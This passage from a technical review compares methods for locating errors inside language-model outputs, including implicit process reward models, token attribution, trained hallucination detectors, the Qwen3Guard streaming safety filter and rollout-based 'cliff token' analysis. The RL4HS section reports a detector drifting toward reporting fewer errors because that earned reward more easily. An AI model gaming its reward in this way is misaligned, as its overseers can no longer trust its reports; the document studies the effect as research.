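Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether their PRM is accurate enough to find errors. They trained it on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each, and tested it by having it choose among up to 64 candidate answers. The DPO version chose correctly 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd, which learns from rollout labels. The DPO version also took far less computing than Math-Shepherd for data preparation and training. But choosing by the plain probabilities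 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had started from, gave a correct answer 45.8% of the time. Answers taken without selection were correct about 39% of the time, so more than half of the DPO version's improvement required no reward training.

### Why fitting the total does not fix the credit

Suppose that training has brought the total reward of the pens response down to −2. The sigmoid turns this into 0.12, which is close to the label of 0. Many sets of step scores add up to −2:

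| | Step 1 | Step 2 (the error) | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the error | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.13 |
| Penalty spread evenly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on the last line | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.13 |

All three rows have the same loss, so training on this response does not favor the first. The same applies to the tokens within a step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to implicit PRMs. It argues that training constrains only the total score, while users need the individual scores to find errors.

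As in weakest-link training, the steps that a wrong response shares with right ones narrow the choice of token scores. If the totals were correct for every possible response, they would determine π and therefore every token score, so the objection does not contradict Yuan and colleagues' proof. But training covers only a handful of responses to each question, and the model has to generalise to the rest. If wrong solutions in the training data share a phrase or a layout, penalising that feature can reduce the loss as much as penalising the errors would. Gao and colleagues warn that the scores may pick up such formatting artefacts.

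### Implicit reward grows with length

A second problem is that the rewards of harmless tokens add up. Yang and colleagues computed implicit rewards for 32 solutions to one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The solutions came from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and its base model served as the reference. In all 32, the running total of the rewards tended to rise as the solution went on, and longer solutions usually ended with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are often longer than right ones, so ranking solutions by implicit reward may favour the wrong ones.

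This is only one example problem, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the same elsewhere. When the trained model writes the text, the expected reward of each token is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative. With the probabilities in the table above, the expected reward is 0.93 × 0.009 − 0.02 × 0.161, or about +0.005. Over 1,000 such tokens, the total is about +5, roughly 30 times the 0.161 lost by writing "6". When the reference model writes the text, the expected reward is about −0.008 per token, so the total drifts downwards. For text by another model, the total could drift either way.

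A fixed threshold on the running total may therefore flag a step only because it comes late in a long response, or miss an error for the same reason. Scoring each step separately removes the drift from earlier steps, but a long step still accumulates more drift than a short one. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training the model to give one score at the end of the response, but that score can't be used to locate errors.

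### Prefix-value learning

Gao and colleagues tested implicit PRMs on ProcessBench and scored each step in two ways. The prefix score adds up the token rewards from the start of the response to the end of the step, and the step score adds up only those within the step. An implicit PRM built on Qwen3-0.6B averaged 23.8 with the prefix score and 25.4 with the step score.

Their remedy, prefix-value learning, trains the scores of partial responses directly. It divides the running total by the number of tokens so far:

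*vₜ* = (β/*t*) × Σᵢ≤ₜ ln(πᵢ / π_ref,ᵢ)

It then compares *vₜ* with the response's label after every token, not only at the end. Every *vₜ* should be above a margin *m* if the final answer is right, and below −*m* if it is wrong. Gao and colleagues set β to 10 and *m* to 5. At that margin, a typical token of a successful response is about 1.65 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model.

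The new loss rules out the last row of the table of penalties. If the whole penalty falls on "She keeps 3", the scores after steps 1 to 3 stay at 0, but they should be well below 0 because the response has a wrong answer.

Labelling every prefix of a wrong response as wrong also marks sound steps such as "4 × 3 = 12" as wrong. But each response works like a single rollout from each of its prefixes, so over many responses a prefix's labels average to something like its probability of success. As with other rollout labels, an early error counts as right if the solution later recovers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

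The remedy raised the ProcessBench average for every model they tried. The figures below use the step score:

| Base model | Implicit PRM | Prefix-value learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 3.4 |

The gain is smallest for the largest model, so undetermined credit may be less of a problem in larger models. Part of the difference may also come from formatting, because the training solutions carried tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which the ProcessBench solutions lack. When the two 8B models chose among answers in the training format, the implicit PRM scored 46.7% and prefix-value learning scored 46.8%.

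Another result fits the explanation less well. With Qwen3-0.6B, the prefix score reached only 32.1, against 39.1 for the step score, even though prefix-value learning trains the score of the whole prefix. This may be partly because the test used the plain running total as the prefix score, whereas training divided it by length.

Gao and colleagues also varied how much weight training gave to each part of the response. With Qwen3-0.6B, emphasising early tokens produced the best score for locating errors (40.1) and the worst for choosing among answers to MATH problems (43.1%). Emphasising late tokens had the opposite effect, with scores of 37.2 for locating errors and 46.5% for choosing answers. A developer who tunes a model by how well it picks answers could therefore make it worse at finding errors.

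All these scores are for steps. To examine single tokens, Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried each of the five most likely next tokens and let the model finish the solution once from each. Across 2,500 branches, the change in score at the new token barely correlated with whether the continuation succeeded (0.02). The accumulated score predicted success somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.64. As Gao and colleagues note, a single token rarely determines the outcome of a long solution. Most of the tokens they tried were probably harmless alternatives, so we can learn little from the test about outright errors like "6". Still, a low score on one token is weak evidence of an error there.

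### Reading a reward model at every token

An ordinary reward model can also produce a score after every token, but developers usually train only the last one. They train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the better response a higher final score. The earlier scores are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) used such models to compare the first halves of two responses. A model built on Qwen3-8B picked the response that was better overall 52.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% when it used the final scores.

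Temporally coherent reward modelling, which Nikulkov introduced in April 2026, trains the score after token *k* to equal the expected final score given the text so far. It adds two penalties to the usual loss:

lookahead penalty = Σ (*sₖ* − *s*_final)²

smoothness penalty = Σ (*sₖ*₋₁ − *sₖ*)²

The lookahead penalty works because the mean is the guess with the smallest average squared error. If a prefix occurs in four training responses, three ending with a score of 2 and one with −2, the best score for the prefix is the mean, 1. The smoothness penalty applies the same idea one token at a time, moving each score towards the next. In both cases, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed. When Nikulkov let the lookahead penalty adjust both scores, the final scores usually became less accurate as the penalty increased.

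With these penalties, the Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 52.0% to 74.3%, and its accuracy on complete responses stayed the same. A 32B model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%.

A token's score is the difference *sₖ* − *sₖ*₋₁. In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the 10 and then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

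To find a faulty step, Nikulkov subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. A step counts as wrong if the difference is below a threshold. The first step has no predecessor, so the score at its first token takes that place. For the pens response, the scores might look like this:

| Step | Score at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
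| 2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

With a threshold of −1, the rule flags only step 2. A rule that flagged every score below 0 would also flag steps 3 and 4. That second rule would do worse on a hard problem, where the expected score may be below 0 before the solution contains an error. The token-to-token score differences within a step add up to the step's change in score, so a reader could look in step 2 for the token with the largest drop.

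That fall may be smaller than it should be. If the scores were exact expectations, a high score would be as likely to fall as to rise. Nikulkov found that high scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further, which means the scores respond too little to the text so far. The smoothness penalty probably contributes, because it discourages all large changes, including those that mark errors.

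For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained an 8B model on the mathematics data that Yuan and colleagues had used for their implicit PRMs. He used results on the GSM8K portion to set each model's threshold and to choose among the plain difference and two variants of it, so the other three portions are the fairer test.

| 8B model | GSM8K | Mean of the other three | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporally coherent, mathematics data | 68.9 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
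| Implicit PRM (DPO) | 72.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| Implicit PRM (DPO), no reference model | 57.7 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| Temporally coherent, general data | 30.1 | 21.3 | 23.7 |

The temporally coherent model has the best overall average, but an implicit PRM without its reference model does slightly better on the three harder portions. Without the reference model, the score depends only on the probability the trained model assigns to each token, so it is similar to token confidence, which a later section covers. Training data mattered more than the choice between these methods. The temporally coherent method scored 23.7 when trained on general human preferences. All four models score well below the 56.5 of a 7B PRM trained on human step labels.

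### Attribution: replacing a token with a blank

Attribution needs no further training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a PRM that already scores steps and ask how its score would change without a given token. They call the method P2T, for "process-to-token". The influence of token *i* is

*Iᵢ* = *R*(*E*) − *R*(*E* with token *i* replaced)

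where *E* is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the PRM, and *R* is the PRM's score. The replacement is a null token, in practice the padding token that developers use to fill empty space. If the PRM gives "20 − 12 = 6" a score of 0.15, and replacing the "6" would raise the score to 0.39, the influence of "6" is 0.15 − 0.39 = −0.24.

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the PRM for every token. P2T instead uses a first-order approximation:

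*Iᵢ* ≈ ∇*R* · (*eᵢ* − *e*_null)

Here *eᵢ* and *e*_null are the embeddings of the token and the null token, and ∇*R* is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each component of *eᵢ* changes. For example, if embeddings had only two components, with *eᵢ* − *e*_null = (1.0, 0.4) and ∇*R* = (−0.3, 0.15), the influence would be −0.30 + 0.06 = −0.24. One forward pass computes the score, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens at once. The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is reliable for small changes but may not be for a change as large as replacing a whole token.

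P2T then shares out the step's score among its tokens. In the October 2026 version, each token receives the step's reward plus an extra amount proportional to the size of its influence, regardless of sign. Faulty steps have a negative reward, so the tokens with the most influence receive the heaviest penalties. An earlier version, which Wu and colleagues presented at the CVPR 2026 conference, makes each token's share proportional to e^*I* and so takes the sign into account. With invented influences, the shares for step 2 are:

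| Token | Influence | Share, October version | Share, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| − | +0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 12 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| = | +0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 6 | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The October version puts most of the penalty on the "6" and the second-largest share on the minus sign, even though the minus sign raised the score. If the step's reward is negative, the conference formula gives the "6" the smallest penalty. Both versions report the same main training results, so those results cannot show which formula is better.

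The signed influence is the natural score for locating errors, since a negative value marks a token that lowered the PRM's score. However, Wu and colleagues found that a language model improved less when trained with rewards that kept the sign. They did not test signed or unsigned scores against marked errors. The choice of null token also affected training. The model's average accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token, 50.3% with the end-of-message token, and 50.6% when every token received the score of its step.

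Even when a token's influence is computed exactly, it measures only the token's effect on the PRM's score, so if the PRM gives a faulty step 0.95, no token will stand out as the cause of a low score. Influence can also fail to single out a wrong token because an error is often a mismatch between several tokens. In "20 − 12 = 6", the three numbers are inconsistent, and hiding the 20 or the 12 might raise the score almost as much as hiding the 6.

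The closest available test of using attribution to find errors is Nikulkov's evaluation of an older method called ABC. ABC divides a reward model's final score among the tokens according to attention weights, which control how much the last token draws on each earlier one. It averaged 24.7 on ProcessBench when applied to Nikulkov's own temporally coherent model, compared with 44.9 for reading the same model's scores directly. P2T might do better because it uses gradients instead of attention and starts from a model that already scores steps.

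## How well do detectors trained on marked words locate errors?

A detector can also learn from text in which the faulty words are already marked. This is similar to a step-scoring PRM, but every token has its own label and gets its own score.

Marked text is slow to produce, and few of its words are faulty. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of summaries, answers and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied material. People marked the parts that the material didn't support. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 13,277 marked spans in RAGTruth's 2.3 million tokens. The median span is five tokens long and the mean is 9.4, so about 5% of the tokens lie in a marked span. Many developers therefore get their labels in other ways, and the method they choose affects what their detectors treat as an error.

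### TokenHD: labels from several critics

TokenHD, which Min and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is trained on marks made by other language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each mathematics problem from three collections. Four "critic" models then read each answer and quoted every faulty fragment they found. Only 64% of the quotes matched the answer exactly, because the critics often changed small details, such as the formatting of a formula. Another model corrected the other quotes in up to three rounds, which raised the share of exact matches to 98%. A token's label from each critic is 1 if the token overlaps a fragment that critic quoted, and 0 otherwise.

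Each critic labels an answer several times, and Min and colleagues average that critic's labels. They then combine the critics in a weighted average, choosing the weights that bring the result closest to reference labels on a small validation set. o4-mini gets a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30 and QwQ-32B about 0.09, which leaves almost nothing for the fourth critic, an 8B model.

Suppose o4-mini marks the "6" in "20 − 12 = 6" in half of its readings, GPT-4.1 marks it in all of them, and the other two critics never do. The weighted label is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.60, while an equal average would be 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5, the token counts as faulty only with the weighted label. In Min and colleagues' comparison of the four critics' combined labels with the reference labels, weighting raised the token F1 on faulty answers from 60.2 to 78.2.

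Because faulty tokens are rare, a detector could reach a low loss by giving every token a low error score. Min and colleagues prevent this by weighting each faulty token by the fraction of tokens that are sound, and vice versa. If 5% of the tokens are faulty, a faulty token has a weight of 0.95 and a sound one 0.05, so the two groups have the same total weight. With this change, the detectors found more of the marked text at the same false-alarm rate.

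They also removed every training answer with a wrong result in which the critics had found no error. This kept bad labels out of the training data but also removed the errors that were hardest to find. About 49,000 answers remained.

### TokenHD's results

Two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, produced the reference labels for the tests, given the same instructions as the critics. The table gives results on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The measure is token F1 for faulty answers and, for answers with no errors to find, the average share of tokens left unflagged.

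| Model | Faulty answers: token F1 | Sound answers: tokens left unflagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 99.7 |

The smallest detector locates errors better than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size that was also one of its critics. It also takes less compute to run, because it scores the tokens directly instead of writing an analysis. But all four critics date from 2025, and newer models may well do better when prompted.

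A detector with an F1 of 64.6 still makes many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, about a third of the tokens it flagged would not be errors, and it would miss about a third of the tokens marked as errors.

Making the detector larger helps mainly on sound answers. In a sound answer of 400 tokens, the 0.6B version would flag about 21 tokens on average and the 8B version about 5. These averages don't show how many sound answers have no flags at all, which matters to a reader who checks every flag. The two sizes differ by one point in F1, which is too small to mean much. In a separate check of the thresholds, the 8B detector's F1 on Math-500 was 60.7 at the same settings.

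Although TokenHD learned only from mathematics, the 8B version did just as well on graduate-level science questions (65.5), olympiad physics (65.9) and financial calculations (64.4). It did worse on computer code and on answers by a different model, Gemini-2.0-Flash. Min and colleagues then added code by both models and mathematics by Gemini to the training data:

| Writer and test | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | With added data |
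|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Math-500 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CodeElo | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Math-500 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, CodeElo | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, LiveCodeBench | 27.6 | 56.8 |

The extra data solved most of the problem on code but hardly helped on Gemini's mathematics, perhaps because Gemini's remaining errors are harder to recognise. A detector that scores well on one model's answers may not score well on another's, even for the same problems.

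### Is TokenHD really 30 to 57 points better than a PRM?

Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD-8B with the 72B PRM from Zhang and colleagues. That PRM scores only whole steps, so for the comparison they gave each token the score of its step.

| Test | 72B PRM | TokenHD-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 34.6 | 64.6 | 30 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 21.6 | 68.5 | 47 |
| FinQA (finance) | 13.7 | 64.4 | 51 |
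| OlympiadBench, physics | 13.8 | 65.9 | 52 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.1 | 65.5 | 57 |

Spreading the score evenly puts the PRM at a large disadvantage. Suppose that it flags exactly the right step and nothing else, and that the reference marks a share *p* of that step's tokens. Recall is then 1 and precision is *p*, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If *p* is 0.2, for example when only the "6" counts as wrong among the five tokens of "20 − 12 = 6", F1 is 0.33. That is close to the PRM's score of 34.6 on Math-500, which could therefore come from a PRM that nearly always picks the right step. It could also come from one that picks the right step much less often, if the marks usually cover half a step or more. Longer marks are likely because GPT-5 and o3 were told to mark complete fragments instead of isolated symbols.

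This dilution alone is unlikely to explain the PRM's score of 8.1 on science questions. A PRM that always flagged the right step would score that low only if the marks covered about 4% of that step. The PRM must have missed or misplaced many errors on these questions. However, its developers had trained it for mathematics, so the widest gaps are on subjects it was not designed for.

The reference also covers more errors than the PRM was trained to find. GPT-5 and o3 marked every error in an answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first error from their training data. TokenHD, by contrast, was trained on answers by the same writer as in the main tests, marked under the same instructions. Some of its lead must come from learning how much text such a mark usually covers.

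The comparison shows that evenly spread step scores are a poor way to highlight individual words, but not that TokenHD is better at picking the faulty step. One could test that by combining TokenHD's token scores into step scores and running both models on ProcessBench.

Another experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that the finer marks may matter less than one would expect from the 30 points. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct its own wrong answers to Math-500 problems. It corrected 16.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when TokenHD's scores marked the suspect paragraphs, and 19.9% when they marked the suspect tokens.

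Using GPT-5 and o3 as the reference is a separate weakness. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average F1 scores of 42.2 for GPT-5 and 51.2 for o3 on RAGTruth, where people had marked the spans. GPT-5 found 71% of the text that people had marked, but only 30% of the text it flagged had been marked. Finding unsupported statements is a different task from finding mistakes in mathematics, and human raters gave TokenHD's reference labels high marks. Still, the 64.6 measures agreement with two language models, and we can't assume that the detector would agree equally well with people.

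### TLDR: planting errors in correct text

Developers can do without a critic by creating the errors themselves. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for image descriptions by having a language model change a few words of a correct one, for example from "a dog chasing a ball" to "a cat chasing a ball". The changes covered eight types of error, including wrong counts, colours, positions and objects. A second model discarded changes that were only paraphrases or belonged to the wrong type. Comparing the two versions word by word then gives the token labels, with "cat" marked as bad and the rest as good.

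Fu and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on these labels. The larger one, with 11 billion parameters, classified 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens were good, so labeling every token good would also score above 95%. Its average precision on the bad tokens was only 45.7%, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o prompted to do the same task.

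Planted errors have exact boundaries, which makes them convenient for training and testing. But they may not resemble the errors that models make on their own, so Min and colleagues chose not to use them. Fu and colleagues did a small check on real errors in captions that three other models wrote for 100 images. Human annotators found that the detector missed errors in about 9% to 10% of sentences. The check focused on missed errors, so it provides little information about false alarms. The detector also sped up human correction of captions, which a later section covers.

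### Checking names, dates and citations on the web

Invented details suit token labels because a name or date has clear boundaries and can be looked up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had language models write long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, citations and similar details and searched the web for evidence. A detail counted as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it or gave it too little support.

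Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that works on the internal activations of a language model. For each token, it computes

*pᵢ* = σ(**w** · **h***ᵢ* + *b*)

where **h***ᵢ* is the vector of activations for the token, from a layer near the end of the model, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The probe can run while the model is writing and adds almost no computation.

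A marked detail is often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. If the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" error scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it has found the error, but the average cross-entropy loss over the four tokens is 1.58. Obeso and colleagues therefore add a second loss that uses only the highest score in the detail, which here gives −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the detail is correct, this second loss is low only when every token in it has a low score. Training starts with the ordinary loss on all tokens and gradually shifts to the second one.

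The best version of the probe, which also adjusts the language model itself slightly, had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Entropy and other measures of the model's uncertainty reached about 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details, the probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 100 details, of which 20 are hallucinated, it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag 8.

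These figures overstate how well the probe locates errors in running text. Obeso and colleagues scored only the details that Claude had already picked out, so a flag on the text between them would not count as a false alarm. A test on mathematics used the highest token score in each answer to predict whether the answer was wrong. The AUROC was again high, at 0.88, but the test did not measure whether the probe located the error within the answer.

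The labels also contain mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

Unlike TokenHD, the probes worked almost as well on other models' text as on their own model's. Across five models, the AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text. A probe therefore doesn't have to be part of the model whose text it checks.

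### Qwen3Guard: finding where harmful content begins

A safety filter that stops a response while a model is still writing it has to find the first harmful token. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) made training labels for this task by combining rollouts with a judge, much as Zhang and colleagues had done for mathematical steps.

For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write continuations, and a separate safety classifier checks the completed responses. The prefix fails this test if the classifier rates at least 85% of them unsafe or "controversial" (harmful depending on context). This test alone would often place the start of the harm too early. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions, most continuations of "Sure, here is" may be harmful, although those words are not. A large language model therefore also judges whether the prefix is harmful by itself. The harm is taken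 to start at the first token where the prefix fails both tests. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response.

As in the weakest-link method, these labels mark where the unsafe text starts but not where it ends, so a harmless closing sentence also counts as unsafe.

The detector flags a response only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, so a single odd token doesn't trigger it. Qwen tested it on 813 responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, and the first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of them. The annotators marked sentences because people agree poorly on single tokens, so this figure measures accuracy by sentence. It also covers only the clearer cases, because Qwen dropped the responses on which the annotators still disagreed.

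Locating harm was harder in responses that included the model's reasoning before its answer. The detector caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these responses.

### RL4HS: reasoning before naming the spans

Detectors that learn from human marks can use the fact that errors form runs of words. In RAGTruth, the token after a marked one is also marked about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after an unmarked one. *CORTEX* (2026) therefore smooths its token scores, which raises a low score between two high ones. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) labels each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, the inside of one, or outside. This keeps two neighbouring errors separate, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. Scoring tokens first also worked best in *ToolHACE*, where simple token classifiers outperformed classifiers that scored whole spans.

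RL4HS, by Su and colleagues, is a language model that lists the unsupported fragments of a text instead of scoring each token. Before listing them, it writes out its reasoning, comparing the claims in the text with the source material. A program then finds the fragments in the text and compares them with the human marks. Su and colleagues call their measure span F1, but it counts shared characters and does not require the boundaries to match.

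This F1 also serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the text has no marked errors and the model lists none, the reward is 1. The model writes 16 responses for each text, and training favours those with above-average rewards. It is easier to get the full reward by listing no errors in a sound text than by naming the exact fragments in a faulty one. The model therefore gradually learned to report fewer errors, and its recall fell.

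The training method standardises the rewards for each text by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so lowering the reward for an empty list does not help. If half of the responses to a sound text earn 1 and half earn 0, the standardised values are +1 and −1, and they stay the same if the reward of 1 is halved to 0.5. Su and colleagues instead halve the standardised values for sound texts. For the 7B model, this raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2%, lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%, and raised F1 from 54.2 to 55.9.

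| Model | Average F1 on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 29.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 42.2 |
| o3, prompted | 51.2 |
| 7B model trained on the marks, no reasoning | 50.1 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 55.9 |
| 14B model trained on the marks, no reasoning | 55.4 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement over the prompted Qwen model comes from training on the human marks. Reasoning and the F1 reward add another 5.8 points at 7B and 2.9 at 14B. The trained models could also learn what RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark, which GPT-5 and o3 could only infer from the instructions.

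### What counts as an error

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, RL4HS flagged the statement that red blood cells have a biconcave disk shape. This is true, but the supplied passages don't mention it, so the flag is correct under RAGTruth's rules. A web search would have confirmed the statement, so the method of Obeso and colleagues would have treated it as supported. Conversely, if a response repeats a false date from the supplied source, RL4HS should accept the date and a web-based check should flag it.

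| Detector | What a flag means | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD | A wrong calculation, inference or claim in a solution | GPT-5 and o3 |
| TLDR | Words that do not fit the image | Planted changes |
| Probe by Obeso and colleagues | A name, date, citation or similar detail without support on the web | Claude with web search |
| Qwen3Guard | Harmful content has begun, whether true or false | People, who marked the first harmful sentence |
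| RL4HS | A statement without support in the supplied material | People, who marked spans |

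## What does a sudden drop in the chance of success mark?

The detectors in the previous section learned from text with the errors already marked. Another approach needs only the correct final answer. It tracks the success probability, the chance that a continuation from a given prefix reaches that answer, and looks for a token where this probability suddenly falls. That token is sometimes the error, but often it isn't, because a model can become likely to fail before it writes anything false.

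### Estimating the chance of success at every token

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of success after every token by running 64 rollouts from that point. If 44 of them reach the correct answer, the estimate is 44/64, or 0.69. The Math-Shepherd step labels came from eight rollouts after every step.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, and the success probability collapsed exactly at the error, the 7 written in place of the 3.

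A small drop may be only noise. Suppose the true success probability is 0.5 both before and after a token. With 64 rollouts, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/64) = 0.0625, and the difference between the two has a standard error of 0.088. The estimate would then fall by more than 0.1 at about one token in eight. A solution that stayed near 0.5 for 300 tokens would contain dozens of false drops.

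Ko and colleagues therefore count a drop only if it satisfies

drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, with SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/64 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/64)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the estimates before and after the token. The 0.1 excludes drops too small to matter. The second term allows for noise, since a chance fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. They call a token that passes this test a cliff token.

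If the chance of success falls from 0.69 to 0.34 at a token, the standard error is 0.083 and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236. The drop of 0.35 exceeds the threshold, so the token is a cliff. A fall from 0.69 to 0.50 is a drop of only 0.19, which is below its threshold of 0.240, so that token is not a cliff.

The threshold lies between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the two estimates. If the true probability stays at 0.5, a token passes the test by chance about 0.3% of the time. The rule tests hundreds of tokens in a solution without correcting for the number of tests, so it is not unusual for a solution to contain a false cliff. False cliffs are less likely where the success probability is near 0 or 1, because the estimates vary less there.

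### Resampling before and after a cliff

Ko and colleagues applied the rule to seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (grade-school problems), 100 from MATH-500 and all 30 from the 2025 AIME. The 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliff tokens, concentrated in 358 solutions. Raising the 0.1 in the rule to 0.2 would have left only 202 cliff tokens.

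For each wrong solution with a cliff, they generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. The table shows how often a single continuation was correct (pass@1) on GSM1K.

| Model | Wrong solutions with a cliff | Resampled before the cliff | Resampled after the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
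| Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The success rate of two of the Llama models more than doubled when one token was removed. Every solution had at least one correct continuation in 64 attempts from before the cliff. But the rule nearly guarantees this, because it can select a token only if the success probability before that token was at least 0.18. At that rate, the chance of 64 failures in a row is a few in a million.

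The new continuations were independent of the rollouts that had identified the cliffs, so they also provide a check on whether the drops were real. The rule for identifying a cliff required a drop of at least 0.18 in the original rollouts. In the new continuations, the average drop, weighted by the number of solutions, was 0.23 for the 242 wrong solutions but only 0.11 for the 116 solutions that ended correctly. Because 0.11 is below the 0.18 minimum, some of the cliffs in the correct solutions must have been chance results.

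Those 116 solutions make up 32.4% of all solutions with a cliff. Within each model family, larger models recovered more often. Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 17 of 33 solutions with a cliff, compared with 16 of 58 for Qwen3-0.6B. A cliff is therefore a sign that a solution may fail, but a fairly weak one for a capable model.

### Can a token the model was sure of cause a drop?

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types by how the model chose the token:

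- A deterministic cliff is the model's most likely token, and the model gave it a probability above 0.99.
- An uncertain cliff is also the most likely token, but the model was less sure of it.
- A sampled-off cliff is a less likely token that the model picked by chance, because sampling doesn't always take the top choice.

About 53% of the cliffs in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions were sampled-off. For Qwen3-8B, the largest group was deterministic cliffs, at 48%. Ko and colleagues also replaced the token at each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's most likely token. This raised the success probability in 15 cases.

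The deterministic cliffs are harder to accept as real drops. Suppose the model gives a token the probability *q*, and the success probability after that token is *a*. Before the token, the success probability is an average over everything the model might write next:

success before = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (average success after the other tokens)

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the drop is at most (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). If *q* is 0.99, the success probability can fall by no more than 0.01, but the rule requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18. A deterministic cliff is therefore almost certainly sampling noise. About 207 of the 709 cliffs (29%) are deterministic.

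The same limit matters for locating errors. If a model is certain to write "6" after "20 − 12 =", its rollouts from before the "6" already contain the mistake, and most of them fail. The success probability is therefore already low before the "6" and does not drop there. It either fell earlier, when the model became committed to the mistake, or was low from the start. A large drop can occur only where the model had a good chance of writing something else, which is one reason to look at the model's confidence, the subject of the next section.

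### Training on cliffs

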